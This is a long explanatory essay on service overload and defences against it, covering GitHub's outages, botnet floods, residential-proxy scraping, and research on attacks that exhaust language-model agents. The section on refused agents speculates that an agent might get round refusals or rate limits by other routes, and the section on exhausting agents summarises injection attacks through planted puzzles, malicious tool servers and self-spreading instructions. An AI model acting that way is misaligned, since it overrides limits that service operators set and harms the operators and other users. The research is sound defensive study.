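GitHub attributes its growth largely to AI-assisted and agentic development. That growth probably contributed to the August outages by using up spare capacity, which left the systems vulnerable. The August 6 deployment would probably have gone unnoticed if the other sites had had more spare capacity. GitHub also acknowledged that before August 26 its shared infrastructure had not kept up with the growth of Actions.

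Ordinary faults turned high load into long outages: GitHub's automatic scaling monitored the wrong component, old bugs caused needless retries, and the Actions database had no automatic protection. In its own analysis, GitHub attributed the August 17 outage to a misconfigured scaling policy. Fedorov wrote that neither that outage nor the one on August 6 came from a code or configuration change, which may be true of recent changes. Several other incidents had little to do with load. In May, for example, an automated review system suspended the account that GitHub Actions used, and in July an expired security certificate disrupted job starts.

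The newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer asked in the spring why AI traffic was breaking GitHub but not its competitors, and suggested that the problem might be self-inflicted. In *The Pulse*, it cited an outside estimate that GitHub had been fully available only 85.51 percent of the time over 90 days. On average, at least one part was down for about three and a half hours a day, although most users would not have needed every part. The comparison with competitors is a fair challenge to GitHub's explanation, but supporting it would require figures on how fast the competitors' traffic grew.

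In its accounts of these incidents, GitHub does not give the proportion of commits, requests or Actions runs that came from agents. It also does not say whether agents, people or ordinary scripts caused the August 17 peak and the August 26 burst, or whether a few customers accounted for much of either. Without this information, outsiders can't tell how much similar agents acting at the same moment contributed, compared with a general rise in use. Surfing Complexity also criticised GitHub's first analysis of the August 17 outage for omitting how engineers diagnosed the problem. In its status updates during the outage, GitHub had alternated between announcing that it had found the cause and reporting new trouble.

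### The search outage of April 27

On April 27, GitHub's search system became overloaded, and lists of issues and pull requests that depended on it came up empty. GitHub initially thought that a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, had probably attacked it. Within weeks, in its April 2026 report, GitHub instead attributed the overload to anonymous scraping that came from more than 600,000 network addresses and was designed to stay within the limits on its public API.

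This scraping made up 30 percent of the day's searches but arrived within four hours. If ordinary searches were spread evenly over the day, it would have raised the load in those hours to about three and a half times the usual level. Up to 65 percent of searches failed or timed out in the first hour and 45 minutes.

A rate limit on each address could do little here, because 600,000 addresses each sending one search a minute would together send GitHub 10,000 a second. The engineers blocked the traffic after finding that all the requests carried matching information about the sender. GitHub did not name the scraper's owner or say whether AI agents were involved. It also did not rule out a botnet of hijacked computers, which can be used for scraping as well as for attacks.

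### Remedies and their limits

After the August outages, GitHub promised to use retry budgets between its own services. A retry budget caps retries at a fixed fraction of a client's ordinary requests, such as one retry for every ten. In the example with 800 new requests a second, this would hold the load to 880 and let the service recover. But retries multiply across layers, so if each of three layers had the same 10 percent budget, the load could reach 800 × 1.1³, or about 1,065 a second, which is just over capacity. Retrying at only one layer is therefore safer.

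A retry budget limits a client's retries to a percentage of its ordinary traffic, so an owner can't raise that percentage by splitting work among many agents. But the limit works only if the client software includes it, and GitHub can add budgets to its own services but not to other people's agents.

A circuit breaker cuts off or reduces requests to a component that shows signs of failing, then lets some through to test whether it has recovered. GitHub planned one for the Actions database after August 26. Choosing a reliable sign of failure is difficult. On May 7, a safeguard slowed writes to a database so that copies that had fallen behind could catch up. Those copies were not serving users, but the slowdown stopped Copilot's coding agent from starting new sessions on pull requests. A circuit breaker also can't replace the component that failed. After a web search provider broke down in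 July, GitHub planned a breaker that would report search as unavailable, and acknowledged that it still needed a second provider to return results.

Load shedding directly interrupts the sustaining loop. If the service in the example could refuse excess requests instantly and without using any capacity, it would still complete 1,000 requests a second in time for clients to use them. Only 800 new requests arrive each second, so the retries would soon die out. Huang and colleagues found that engineers had used direct load shedding, including throttling, in more than 55 percent of their cases. GitHub reported in June 2026 that it was trying load shedding on 5 percent of its live database traffic. In September it reported that overload protection for its code storage had cut the longest delays by 78 percent while the storage served 6.4 percent more traffic, but it did not explain how it had measured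 this.

Rate limits can themselves cause outages. On April 9, a bug applied one installation's rate limit to all users of Copilot's coding agent. About 84 percent of new sessions were delayed, and waits reached 54 minutes instead of the usual 15 to 40 seconds. Emergency blocks can also stay in place too long. GitHub's *When protections outlive their purpose* describes how engineers traced legitimate users' errors through several layers of defences to find which layer was blocking the requests.

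The June 8 incident provides some good evidence for isolation, which means giving different kinds of traffic separate resources. During a flood of abusive anonymous requests, an average of 17 percent of signed-out users' requests to the affected pages timed out because of the extra load. Signed-in users had their own servers and noticed nothing, but some automated workflows failed because they downloaded files through the anonymous service. Search had no such separation on April 27, because GitHub had judged other systems to be at greater risk.

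More capacity makes a failure less likely to start, but it may not end one already under way. In the example, doubling capacity to 2,000 requests a second would still leave the service short of the 2,400 its clients were sending. Growth can also use up the new capacity, as GitHub's experience suggests. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining mathematical models and simulations to predict when a service becomes vulnerable, which would help operators decide how much spare capacity to keep.

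### When a refused agent tries something else

All these remedies become less predictable if clients respond to a refusal in new ways. Even conventional software often handles an unexpected response badly. On May 5, one of GitHub's own systems exceeded a rate limit but did not slow down, because its backoff rule did not cover the response code it received. On June 10, a fault made GitHub return code 401 (Unauthorized) to users with valid credentials, and applications responded by logging in repeatedly.

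An agent driven by a language model might handle such messages better, since it can read an explanation and wait, but it might also look for another way to finish its task. An agent that can't search a project's code could download the whole project and search it locally, which may put more load on GitHub than the original request. The download would probably count as new work under a retry budget, and a circuit breaker on the search system would not stop it.

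Switching can also relieve an overloaded service. On August 27, more than half of Copilot's requests to the Kimi K3 model failed at the worst point because of trouble at the company hosting it. Users who chose another model or let Copilot choose were unaffected. This worked because the other models had capacity to spare. If two services can each handle 1,000 requests a second and each receives 600, moving all the traffic from a failed service to the other would overload it too. Ezaki and colleagues found crowding among agents choosing between two servers, which makes such a rush plausible, but GitHub did not report how agents responded to refusals during these incidents.

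In April, GitHub announced new limits on Copilot because many users were running a lot of work at once, which it accepted could be legitimate. *Enforcing new limits and retiring Opus 4.6 Fast from Copilot Pro+* (2026) describes limits for particular models and limits for the reliability of the service overall. An agent could get around a limit on one model by switching to another, but an overall limit could still count its requests. Protection at the database that is running out of capacity is even harder to avoid, because it works however agents reword their requests or divide them among accounts. But unless GitHub can tell whose requests they are, that protection will also turn away human developers.

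## Botnet floods and the defences built against them

GitHub's engineers first blamed the April search outage on a botnet. A botnet is an extreme case of one operator with many identities, because each hijacked machine has its own network address and usually belongs to someone who doesn't know it is infected. Engineers were designing defences against botnets long before anyone needed to limit AI agents.

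### The Aisuru botnet

The Aisuru botnet, which researchers first identified in August 2024, infects home routers, security cameras and similar devices. Nobody outside the botnet has a precise count of its machines. Journalist Brian Krebs's news site, KrebsOnSecurity (2025), put the number at 700,000 or more. Two Cloudflare estimates differ by a factor of two to eight. *Aisuru botnet* (2025) gave about 500,000, double the figure of four weeks earlier, and *Cloudflare's 2025 Q3 DDoS threat report* (Yoachimik and Pacheco, 2025) gave 1 to 4 million.

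The size of its attacks is better documented because the companies that received them could measure the traffic in terabits per second (Tbps), or trillions of bits per second.

| Date | Peak (Tbps) | Target |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 6.3 | The KrebsOnSecurity website |
| October 24, 2025 | 15.7 | One address on Azure, Microsoft's cloud |
| October 2025 | 29.7 | A target on Cloudflare's network |
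| November 2025 | 31.4 | A target on Cloudflare's network |

The November attack lasted 35 seconds, and The Hacker News (2026) attributes it to Aisuru and its variant Kimwolf. Cloudflare announced no larger attack in its reports on the first nine months of 2026.

On March 19, 2026, authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany acted against Aisuru, Kimwolf and two other botnets. The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world's largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) reports that the four botnets had infected more than three million devices and that Aisuru alone was used to send more than 200,000 attack commands. In May, Canadian police arrested a man on suspicion of building and running Kimwolf, KrebsOnSecurity reported.

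It is hard to tell how much the takedown helped. In its third-quarter report, Cloudflare (2026) counted 251 attacks above 1 Tbps, down from 805 in the second quarter, and suggested that the takedown might explain the drop. The timing fits that explanation poorly, because the company's report on the first half of the year (Cloudflare, 2026) recorded only about 130 such attacks in the first quarter, which means the peak came straight after the takedown. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) noted in March that other botnets had already copied Kimwolf's way of spreading and were competing for the same devices, which remain just as insecure after the operators' servers are seized.

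By October 2025 Aisuru's operators had changed their software so that infected devices could also serve as residential proxies, which send a paying customer's traffic through other people's home connections. Benjamin Brundage, whose company Synthient tracks these services, told KrebsOnSecurity that one proxy seller's addresses exactly matched a set he had already traced to Aisuru. Much of the demand for residential proxies comes from firms that scrape websites for AI companies. A website can therefore receive attack traffic, scraper requests and a household's own browsing from the same home IP address. NETSCOUT's *Attacks on Demand* (2026) confirms this overlap, reporting that residential proxy addresses were among the sources of attacks in the first half of 2026.

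Blocking addresses therefore has a drawback, and its benefit varies. In its early analysis, Cloudflare found that 74 percent of Aisuru's attacking addresses were active for two days or less, so a list of them would soon be out of date. In the first nine days of October, however, the proportion of traffic from addresses that had attacked before rose from 43 to nearly 87 percent, so a blocklist would have worked much better in that period than in September.

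### Many machines and cheap requests

A botnet gets much of its advantage from the number of machines in it. The Azure attack came from more than 500,000 addresses, according to ThaiCERT's *Microsoft Mitigates the Largest Cloud DDoS Attack Ever Recorded* (2025), so each sent no more than about 31 megabits a second on average. One household streaming high-quality video might use as much. If the target had been an ordinary server with a connection of 10 gigabits a second, a throttle would have had to limit each of 500,000 addresses to 20 kilobits a second to keep the total within that capacity, which is too slow for normal browsing. The throttle would also have to be upstream of the server, because one on the server itself can't help once the connection is full.

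An attacker can also choose requests that take little work to send and a lot to serve. The best-known recent example is the "rapid reset" attacks of August 2023, which used a feature of HTTP/2, a version of the web's protocol. HTTP/2 lets a client send many requests over one connection without waiting for answers, and cancel any it no longer wants. Servers limited how many requests a client could have open at once, but a cancelled request no longer counted towards that limit, even though the server had already started work on it. A client that kept cancelling its requests could therefore keep sending new ones without reaching the limit.

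The largest of these attacks on Cloudflare's customers peaked at 201 million requests a second, against an earlier record of 71 million, according to Cloudflare's *Famous DDoS attacks*. Cloudflare estimated that the botnet had only about 20,000 machines, so each sent about 10,000 requests a second. Google faced a larger attack, at 398 million requests a second. The existing limit on open requests had worked as designed, but it did not restrict the work of starting requests, which was the scarce resource. Software makers responded by counting cancellations too and closing the connections of clients that cancelled too often.

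### Checking source addresses

Some floods rely on forged source addresses. In a reflection attack, the attacker sends small queries to servers that answer anyone and gives the victim's address as the sender's. The answers go to the victim and can be tens or hundreds of times larger than the queries. If they are fifty times larger, machines that can together send 10 gigabits of queries per second produce a flood of 500 gigabits per second.

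Internet providers can prevent this by dropping any packet that leaves a customer's connection with a source address that doesn't belong to that customer. Paul Ferguson and Daniel Senie set this out as recommended practice in 2000. But providers have little incentive to do it because they gain nothing directly. Filtering protects people on other networks, while a provider's own customers remain exposed to networks that don't filter.

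Filtering also does nothing against machines that use their real addresses, and a botnet of half a million devices has little need to hide any one of them. NETSCOUT classed 64 percent of the attacks it recorded in the first half of 2026 as direct, meaning not reflected, a share that had grown for three half-years in a row. Cloudflare described a shift towards reflection over the same months. But its main figure, 34 percent of attacks, combines reflected traffic with floods that botnets send straight to a victim's name servers (the machines that translate a site's name into an address), so it is weaker evidence of that shift than it seems.

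Attackers can also switch methods faster than providers can close them off. One type of reflection attack grew nearly sevenfold from the first to the second quarter of 2026, then almost vanished in the third, while another more than tripled.

### Absorbing the flood

A company with enough network capacity can absorb a flood. It announces the same network address from many sites, and internet routing carries each packet to a nearby one, which divides the flood among the sites. Each site discards what looks like attack traffic and passes on the rest. Cloudflare has sites in more than 330 cities with a total capacity of 500 Tbps, and the record attack would fill about 6 percent of that.

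Size also helps because a company that protects millions of sites has often encountered an attacker's machines before. Yoachimik and Pacheco reported that nearly 70 percent of attacks made of web requests came from botnets Cloudflare already recognised. The response has to be automatic because attacks are often short. In the third quarter of 2026, 96 percent of attacks on the network layer (floods of packets rather than web requests) ended in under ten minutes, usually before a person could have read the alert. Cloudflare sells automatic protection, so it has reason to stress the need for it, but no engineer could have responded to a 35-second attack.

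According to Cloudflare, even a short attack can cause unstable routing, retransmissions and timeouts that take hours or days to clear up. The metastable failures at GitHub and AWS followed the same pattern, but here the trigger is a flood.

Absorption depends on the attack being spread as widely as the defences. An average Cloudflare city has about 1.5 Tbps of capacity, so a flood from one region could strain the sites there even if it is small compared with the whole network's capacity. Absorption also protects only the target. By October 2025 many of Aisuru's devices were on the networks of American internet providers, and their outgoing floods slowed the service of neighbours who had no infected devices. Roland Dobbins of NETSCOUT, quoted by KrebsOnSecurity, described outbound attacks of more than 1.5 Tbps and hardware failures in the providers' routers.

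Most organisations cannot afford to run this defence themselves, so they rent it from the same few companies. Cloudflare's network protects more than a fifth of the web. One company's mistake can therefore take down many otherwise unrelated sites, as Cloudflare's faulty configuration file did in November 2025.

### Asking routers upstream

In 2002, Ratul Mahajan and colleagues proposed a different approach, called pushback, to stop a flood closer to its sources. A router that has been dropping packets for some time identifies what the excess traffic has in common, such as its destination, and limits all traffic that fits that description. It then sends a request to limit this traffic to the neighbouring routers that supply most of it, and they can pass the request on to their own neighbours.

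The router divides the limit by max-min fairness. Suppose traffic to a victim arrives over three links at 1, 6 and 50 gigabits a second, and the router can accept 10. It allows the links 1, 4.5 and 4.5 respectively, so it drops no traffic from legitimate visitors who arrive over the first link. Each further step upstream at which limits are applied separates more legitimate visitors from the attackers.

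Pushback works if the attackers are concentrated. If each of the three links carries the same mixture of bots and visitors, limiting any of them harms both alike, and asking routers further upstream to limit traffic helps only if the mixture is different there. Half a million infected home devices are mixed in with ordinary customers almost everywhere. Pushback also requires a provider to throttle its own paying customers at the request of another provider's router. Those requests must be hard to forge, or attackers could use them to cut off a victim.

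### Permission to send

On the internet, anyone may send a packet to anyone, and the recipient can object only after it arrives. In 2003, Tom Anderson, Timothy Roscoe and David Wetherall proposed that senders first ask the recipient for permission. A recipient that agrees returns a capability, a token that is hard to forge, and the sender attaches it to later packets. Routers along the way check the token and favour packets that carry a valid one. In a fuller design from 2005 by Xiaowei Yang, Wetherall and Anderson, each capability covers a limited number of bytes for a limited time, so if a recipient approves a sender by mistake, the approval soon runs out.

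The first request can't carry a capability, however, so an attacker can block legitimate first requests by flooding the network with its own. Katerina Argyraki and David Cheriton called this denial of capability in 2005. Yang and colleagues had reserved a small part of each link for requests and used fair queueing to divide it among the paths the requests came by. This limits the damage, but requests from users who share a path with many bots can still be crowded out. Another proposal, Portcullis, required each sender to solve a computational puzzle, a form of proof of work, before sending a request.

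Ahren Studer and Adrian Perrig found a different gap in 2009. Bots can send traffic to each other, so that every recipient consents and every packet has permission, but the flood still fills the links that the bots share with everyone else. Collusion defeats a rule that holds against any single attacker. Two owners of agents could likewise collude to defeat a rule that lets agents contact only those who have agreed to be contacted.

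Capabilities never came into general use on the internet because routers, operating systems and servers would all have had to change. An API key is a similar idea at a higher level, and is much easier to introduce because one company controls the service. But the company still has to decide who gets a key, and attackers can flood the registration page too.

### Speak-up

In *DDoS Defense by Offense* (2006), Michael Walfish and colleagues proposed speak-up, a system that encourages all clients of a server under attack to send more traffic. They reasoned that attackers are probably already sending about as much as they can, while ordinary visitors use very little of their bandwidth, so the extra traffic would come mostly from legitimate visitors.

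Speak-up is meant to defend a server against attacks that use up its processing capacity with requests that look legitimate. A front end called the thinner, which has a large network connection, sits in front of the server. In one version of the design, when the server is overloaded, the thinner asks each waiting client to send filler data. Whenever the server is free, the thinner admits the request whose client has sent the most. The filler works as a bid in an auction, and the amount needed to win rises automatically with demand.

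The result is that clients get service roughly in proportion to the bandwidth they spend. Let c be the number of requests the server can handle per second, g the number that legitimate clients make, and G and B the total bandwidth of the legitimate clients and the attackers. Legitimate clients then get

min(g, c × G/(G + B))

requests a second. Suppose the server can handle 100, legitimate clients make 50, and attackers make 950. If the server picks requests at random, only 5 of the 50 get through. If the two groups have equal bandwidth and use speak-up, legitimate clients are entitled to half the server and all 50 get through. If the attackers have nine times as much bandwidth, 10 get through. To serve every legitimate request, the server needs a capacity of at least

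c = g(1 + B/G)

which is 100 requests a second in the equal case and 500 in the other.

Attackers might time their bids to win when winning takes less traffic. Walfish and colleagues proved that, if the server takes requests at regular intervals, a client that continuously sends a fraction α of the bandwidth gets at least α/2 of the service, half its proportional share, however the attackers time or divide their bandwidth.

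The phrase "or divide" matters for agents because one owner can run many identities. Under fair queueing, an owner with 91 identities gets 91 shares. Speak-up removes that advantage when the agents share a connection, because 91 agents can bid no more in total than a single agent on the same connection. The thinner doesn't need to identify which agents belong to the same owner.

This defence creates a new inequality, because people with slow connections get less service through no fault of their own. An agent on a rented cloud server with 10 gigabits a second could bid 500 times as much bandwidth as someone with a home upload speed of 20 megabits a second. Walfish and colleagues acknowledged the problem and suggested that well-connected proxies could bid on behalf of users with slow connections.

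The extra traffic also slows bystanders' connections. In one of the researchers' own tests, downloads that shared a congested link with speak-up clients took several times as long. Users who pay for every byte they send would also face higher bills. And if an attack fills the thinner's connection, the auction can't take place, so a site needs something like Cloudflare's capacity to use speak-up against a large botnet. Walfish and colleagues replied that the extra traffic flows only during an attack, and that a defence that must tell good clients from bad ones will fail against attackers who imitate good clients well enough.

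I find no easy way around the last objection.

Making clients use bandwidth to get service also works poorly against a botnet, because its operator is using other people's bandwidth. Some later systems, such as the blockchain Solana, use payments or financial stakes instead.

### When every sender looks harmless

Per-sender throttles rely on the assumption that damaging senders send a lot of traffic. In 2003 Aleksandar Kuzmanovic and Edward Knightly showed that this assumption can be false even with a single attacker. A TCP sender that loses many packets at once waits before trying again, and the standard recommended the same minimum wait for every sender. The attacker sends short bursts of traffic timed to hit the senders as they resume, so they lose packets and wait again. It sends nothing between bursts, which keeps its average rate low. In models, simulations and internet experiments,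 the attack cut the victims' connections to a small fraction of their normal speed.

A token bucket permits bursts by design, and a router that looks for heavy senders over a long period will miss an attacker who sends only in short bursts. Measuring over a short period would also catch ordinary senders, whose traffic comes in bursts too. Kuzmanovic and Knightly found that randomising TCP's minimum wait before retransmitting helped only in part. Agents that all use one library's default retry schedule would have a similar weakness, because an attacker could predict when they would retry.

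In the Crossfire attack, which Min Suk Kang, Soo Bum Lee and Virgil Gligor described in 2013, many bots open slow, ordinary-looking connections to many public servers near the target, without sending bursts. The attacker chooses pairs of bots and servers whose routes cross the same few links, so that their combined traffic fills those links and cuts the target off. The target receives none of this traffic, so it has nothing to block. Kang and colleagues worked from measurements of real routes and did not carry out the attack.

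The number of connections is the number of machines multiplied by the number of servers. If 1,000 machines each open a connection of 4 kilobits a second to each of 1,000 servers, the million connections carry 4 gigabits a second in total, but no machine sends or server receives more than 4 megabits a second. Fair queueing by pairs of source and destination, which Demers and colleagues chose, would treat these connections as a million users who each send little traffic.

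Defenders would need to look at the shared link and compare traffic across many sources and destinations, which usually requires providers to cooperate. A simpler, related attack called carpet-bombing is already common. Attackers spread a flood over many addresses in the victim's network so that no single address receives a suspicious amount of traffic. Carpet-bombing made up 4.5 percent of the attacks that NETSCOUT recorded in the first half of 2026, up from 4 percent a year earlier.

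### Exhausting language-model agents

Ordinary floods also hit AI companies. Yoachimik and Pacheco saw attack traffic against a sample of these companies rise by as much as 347 percent in September 2025. But an attacker may not need a flood to exhaust a language-model agent, because the text it reads partly determines how much work it does.

*OverThink*, a 2025 paper by Abhinav Kumar and colleagues, tested this on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The researchers planted unrelated puzzles in web content that a model would consult for a user's question. The models worked on the puzzles and still gave suitable answers, so a user would notice little except the delay. OpenAI's o1, o1-mini and o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 slowed by up to 18 times on one set of questions and 46 times on another. With 46 times the usual reasoning, a question that normally takes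 500 tokens would take 23,000, but a throttle that counts requests would still count only one.

Kumar and colleagues tried having another model filter out irrelevant passages or paraphrase the text before the reasoning model read it. Filtering can remove the puzzles, but it may also remove something the answer needed. It also adds a model call to every question, even though the great majority have not been tampered with.

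*Beyond Max Tokens* (2026) moved the attack to the tools that agents use. A malicious tool server led agents through long chains of calls before returning the correct result. Across six models, single tasks grew to more than 60,000 tokens and cost up to 658 times as much as usual. Capping the length of each answer doesn't prevent this, because each step is short. The extra work also filled 35 to 74 percent of the model server's cache, compared with under 1 percent normally. It roughly halved the throughput of other tasks on the same machine, so one principal's bad choice of tool can slow down agents that don't use that tool.

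*CORBA* (2025) describes an attack that spreads resource exhaustion from agent to agent. Zhenhong Zhou and colleagues gave one agent in a group an instruction that kept it busy and that it passed on to its neighbours. In systems built with the AutoGen and CAMEL frameworks, this blocked most of the agents, and in many cases all of them, however they were connected. The researchers argue that safety training is a poor defence against this attack because the instruction contains nothing that looks harmful. The experiments used small groups of agents running 2024 and early 2025 models, and newer models may be harder to block this way.

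Agents can also get stuck in a loop without much malice. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), by Natalie Shapira and colleagues, describes two agents that kept a conversation going for about nine days after a researcher asked them to relay each other's messages. The loop used only about 60,000 tokens, roughly what the malicious tool server consumed in one task, but nothing in the agents' own behaviour ended it.

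A budget for the whole task, covering every tool call and sub-agent, would limit all of these attacks without anyone having to recognise them, but the right limit is hard to choose. If an owner's legitimate tasks need anywhere from 1,000 to 100,000 tokens, a single budget of 100,000 lets an attacker make the smallest tasks use a hundred times as many tokens as they need.

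## Scrapers that spread over millions of addresses: LWN and Wikimedia

Scrapers can overload a site even when their operators only want its content. In 2025 and 2026, scrapers accessed several free websites from more than a million network addresses at a time. Much of this traffic came through home internet connections, as Aisuru's floods did, but each address sent very little of it.

### What the sites saw

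Jonathan Corbet, editor of the Linux and free software news site LWN, counted nearly 1.2 million addresses in one day in January 2026. In the middle of the year, he reported the most intense scraping yet, from 1.3 million addresses within about two hours. The server held up reasonably well after a lot of earlier work on its defences.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, has far more capacity than LWN, and its engineers worried more about cost. Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025) reported in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* that bots accounted for about 35 percent of page views but at least 65 percent of the most resource-intensive traffic.

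The gap comes from caching. Wikimedia keeps copies of recently requested pages in data centres around the world, so a popular article is easy to serve. A page that nobody has requested for a while has to come from a core data centre, which takes more work. People mostly read popular articles, while bots go through everything, including pages that hardly anyone reads.

If bots make 35 percent of page views but cause 65 percent of cache misses, a bot's page view is about 3.4 times as likely to miss the cache as a person's. For example, if 5 percent of people's page views miss, then out of every 100 page views, the 65 by people produce 3.25 misses and the 35 by bots must produce about 6, a miss rate of 17 percent. The ratio is the same whatever miss rate one assumes for people. The calculation is rough because it assumes that all uncached pages take the same resources to serve.

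Scraping also uses up the spare capacity that a site needs for surges. Between January 2024 and April 2025, the bandwidth Wikimedia used for images, video and other media grew by 50 percent, mostly because of scrapers. When former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, so many people watched a 90-minute video of a 1980 debate that Wikimedia's normal network traffic doubled. Some of its internet connections filled up for about an hour, and pages loaded slowly for some users. Mueller and colleagues wrote that the surge should not have caused trouble by itself.

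HaeB, a Wikipedia editor, replied that Wikimedia was partly at fault. It offers its text as bulk downloads, but it had not offered a bulk download of its media files for over a decade, so even a considerate company had to fetch images one at a time. Mueller answered that scrapers also took text that was available in bulk, probably because their operators prefer one tool that works on every site. Both points seem right, but a bulk download would help only with operators who look for it.

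The Free Software Foundation (FSF) faced a larger botnet. In January 2025, it began scraping Savannah, FSF's site for developing free software, from an estimated five million or so addresses (FSF, 2025). Most requests went to servers that build a web page showing a piece of source code as it stood after a particular change. A project with 500 files and 5,000 changes could have 2.5 million such pages, few of which anyone has read recently. In *Defending Savannah from DDoS attacks*, McMahon (2025) urged scrapers to use standard tools instead, which can copy a whole project and its history in one download.

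Museums, libraries and archives report similar trouble. Of the 43 that responded to a survey for *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline?* (Weinberg, 2025), 39 had seen a recent increase in traffic. Many hadn't noticed any growth in bot traffic until it knocked their collections offline. Weinberg warns that institutions with problems were more likely to respond, so the survey can't show how common the problem is.

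### Two requests from each address

Corbet did not say how many requests LWN received. At another site, Schubert (2025) also found 1.3 million addresses in the logs of a web application during its busy periods, and they averaged slightly more than two requests each. The clients fetched pages without the images or stylesheets that a browser would load, so they were clearly bots.

If LWN's 1.3 million addresses each made two requests in two hours, the site received about 360 requests a second, though each address averaged only one an hour. A limit of 60 requests an hour per address would still let the group send almost 22,000 a second. Holding the group to 100 a second would require limiting each address to one request every 3.6 hours, and a reader who opened LWN's front page and then an article would exceed that limit.

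Fair queueing by address fails for the same reason. A cap on total traffic protects the server, but it also turns away readers. Suppose the site can serve 100 requests a second and receives 360 from the scraper and 10 from people. If it picks requests at random, about 27 percent of the people's requests get through. Mozilla's *Consolidate Fastly rules for Phabricator*, a note on protecting the company's code review site, records that the site's per-address limits work poorly against distributed requests. It suggests limits on blocks of addresses, on networks, or on all traffic.

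### Blocking addresses, then neighbourhoods, then networks

Operators usually begin by blocking individual addresses. At the FSF, the ordinary firewall slowed down at around 65,000 rules, according to Slashdot's *How the FSF Sysadmins are Blocking Botnets with reaction*. The administrators switched to ipset, which stores the addresses in a table that the firewall can search with a single rule. It handled two million addresses at first and later more than five million, and Savannah stayed up.

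Another administrator blocked three million addresses with no improvement, according to the slides *Self hosting self defense*. Almost every address made only one request, so each block came too late to stop anything. The FSF's *Botnet Mitigation with ipset* notes that some machines may have been moving to new addresses, so the FSF's count probably overstated the number of machines.

Blocking single addresses already harms some legitimate readers. Many internet providers have too few addresses and make customers share them (carrier-grade NAT). McMahon found that many of the blocked addresses belonged to such providers, and that the people affected were commonly in China, Brazil and Peru or on mobile networks. The FSF's administrators now keep lists of addresses whose past traffic looked like that of real users, and exempt them from future blocks. McMahon calls this imperfect but "amazingly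 effective". It does little for first-time visitors, who have no such record.

The next step is to block a subnet, a range of neighbouring addresses that often belongs to one provider. This works well against rented servers, whose addresses tend to be close together, but less well against home addresses, which are scattered. If 1.3 million scraper addresses were spread evenly over the roughly 3.7 billion public addresses of the older, still common kind (IPv4), blocking the surrounding 256 addresses each time would shut out around 320 million, nearly 9 percent of the total. Real scrapers cluster more than this, which lowers the figure. But CrowdSec's *Inside a Residential Proxy Botnet* (2026) describes a scraper with 51,000 home addresses and reports no densely populated ranges to block. CrowdSec sells a different method of detecting bots, so it benefits if subnet blocking looks weak.

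A site could go beyond blocking subnets and block whole networks, such as all the customers of one internet provider. When a reader suggested this, Corbet replied that the scrapers were on all the networks, probably including the reader's own. Corbet also asked how LWN could know that a single request for a 2010 article didn't come from a person following a link. Complaining to the providers isn't practical either, since a site that sent two million abuse reports might end up on spam blacklists.

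LWN's countermeasures blocked some readers in January, and Corbet apologised to them. One reader later replied that colleagues could not open LWN at work, although many could at home. A Wikimedia design document gives college campuses as another example of places where strict limits on addresses hurt many people at once.

Administrators can sometimes identify scrapers by the content of their requests. The FSF's administrators found unusual patterns in the scrapers' requests and wrote rules to match them, much as GitHub's engineers had done during the April search outage. Such patterns last only until the scraper's operator changes the software. Corbet has been reluctant to describe LWN's defences in public before working out what will replace them when they fail.

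### How homes become proxies

A residential proxy company passes each request from a customer to a device in somebody's home, and the device fetches the page. The request reaches the website from the home's address, not the customer's, and the company can use a different home for the next request.

Many sites throttle or block requests from cloud data centres, according to a report by the security firm Include Security quoted by KrebsOnSecurity (2026). This is partly why scrapers moved to addresses that belong to paying internet customers. Some scraping services charge customers only for successful requests, but a service that pays little for failed attempts because it uses other people's connections has little reason to slow down when a site is overloaded.

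Home devices become part of these networks in several ways. Cheap TV boxes sold for watching pirated programmes often come with proxy software already installed. Developers of free games, screensavers and VPN apps can earn money by including proxy software in them. Spur, which tracks proxies, found it in 42 percent of the apps available for LG's smart TVs and more than a quarter of those for Samsung's. Both manufacturers have since moved to ban such apps. Other programs openly offer users a small reward for sharing "unused" bandwidth.

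*Your IP, Their Traffic* (Corrons and Rubín, 2026) reports a survey in which only 8.8 percent of American respondents correctly identified how residential proxies work, while 17.2 percent said they were using an app that rewarded them for sharing bandwidth. After hearing an explanation, 76.5 percent said they would be concerned about strangers' traffic going through their homes. Corrons and Rubín work for Gen, a company that sells security software. They point out that businesses use residential proxies legitimately, such as to compare prices and check that advertisements appear where they should.

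### The action against NetNut

NetNut was one of the largest of these companies. In June 2026 several security firms linked it to Popa, a botnet made up largely of TV boxes. Synthient found devices with Popa's software forwarding traffic from NetNut's customers. It also examined more than 20 publishers that distributed the software and saw none of them ask users for consent. NetNut's parent company, Alarum Technologies, rejected the term "botnet" and called the findings inaccurate. It said NetNut checked its customers and placed great emphasis on consent.

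Lumen, which runs part of the internet's backbone, counted between 1.5 and 2.5 million Popa addresses a day. A Nokia researcher saw 750,000 sources in a day on only 26 of at least 359 relay servers, and thought the number of devices might be far higher. If the other relays were equally busy and no source used more than one, the total would be around ten million.

On July 2, the FBI and its partners seized hundreds of internet domains connected to NetNut and Popa, as KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported. Google disabled accounts that NetNut used to control devices, and Android's built-in protection began disabling apps containing NetNut's software. Google (2026) believed that NetNut had lost millions of devices as a result. Alarum said it would cooperate with the investigation.

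The FSF confirmed that at least some of the scraping of Savannah had come through Popa. A correspondent told Corbet that a colleague who tracks proxies had seen LWN's address in data on NetNut's traffic. Corbet hoped the action against NetNut would bring some relief but did not expect it to last. An earlier action in January, against NetNut's biggest competitor, IPIDEA, had reduced the scraping considerably, but only for a few months.

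The calm tends to be short because, according to Google, a proxy company that loses its own devices can buy capacity from competitors and resell it under its own name, so its customers may barely notice. IPIDEA did this, and many other brands had been reselling NetNut. On November 2, Google and its partners dismantled another proxy botnet of more than 1.3 million TV boxes, KrebsOnSecurity reported. These actions may raise the price of home IP addresses for a while, but so far they have not ended the supply.

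### Unknown customers

Site operators often do not know who commissions the scraping. The FSF thought that Savannah's scrapers were probably collecting training data for a language model, but added, "We do not know who or what is behind this." In Weinberg's survey, 27 of the 39 institutions with more traffic attributed the increase to bots collecting AI training data, and seven others thought such bots might be contributing. Some bots identify themselves, but attributions for the others are based largely on the timing and behaviour of the traffic.

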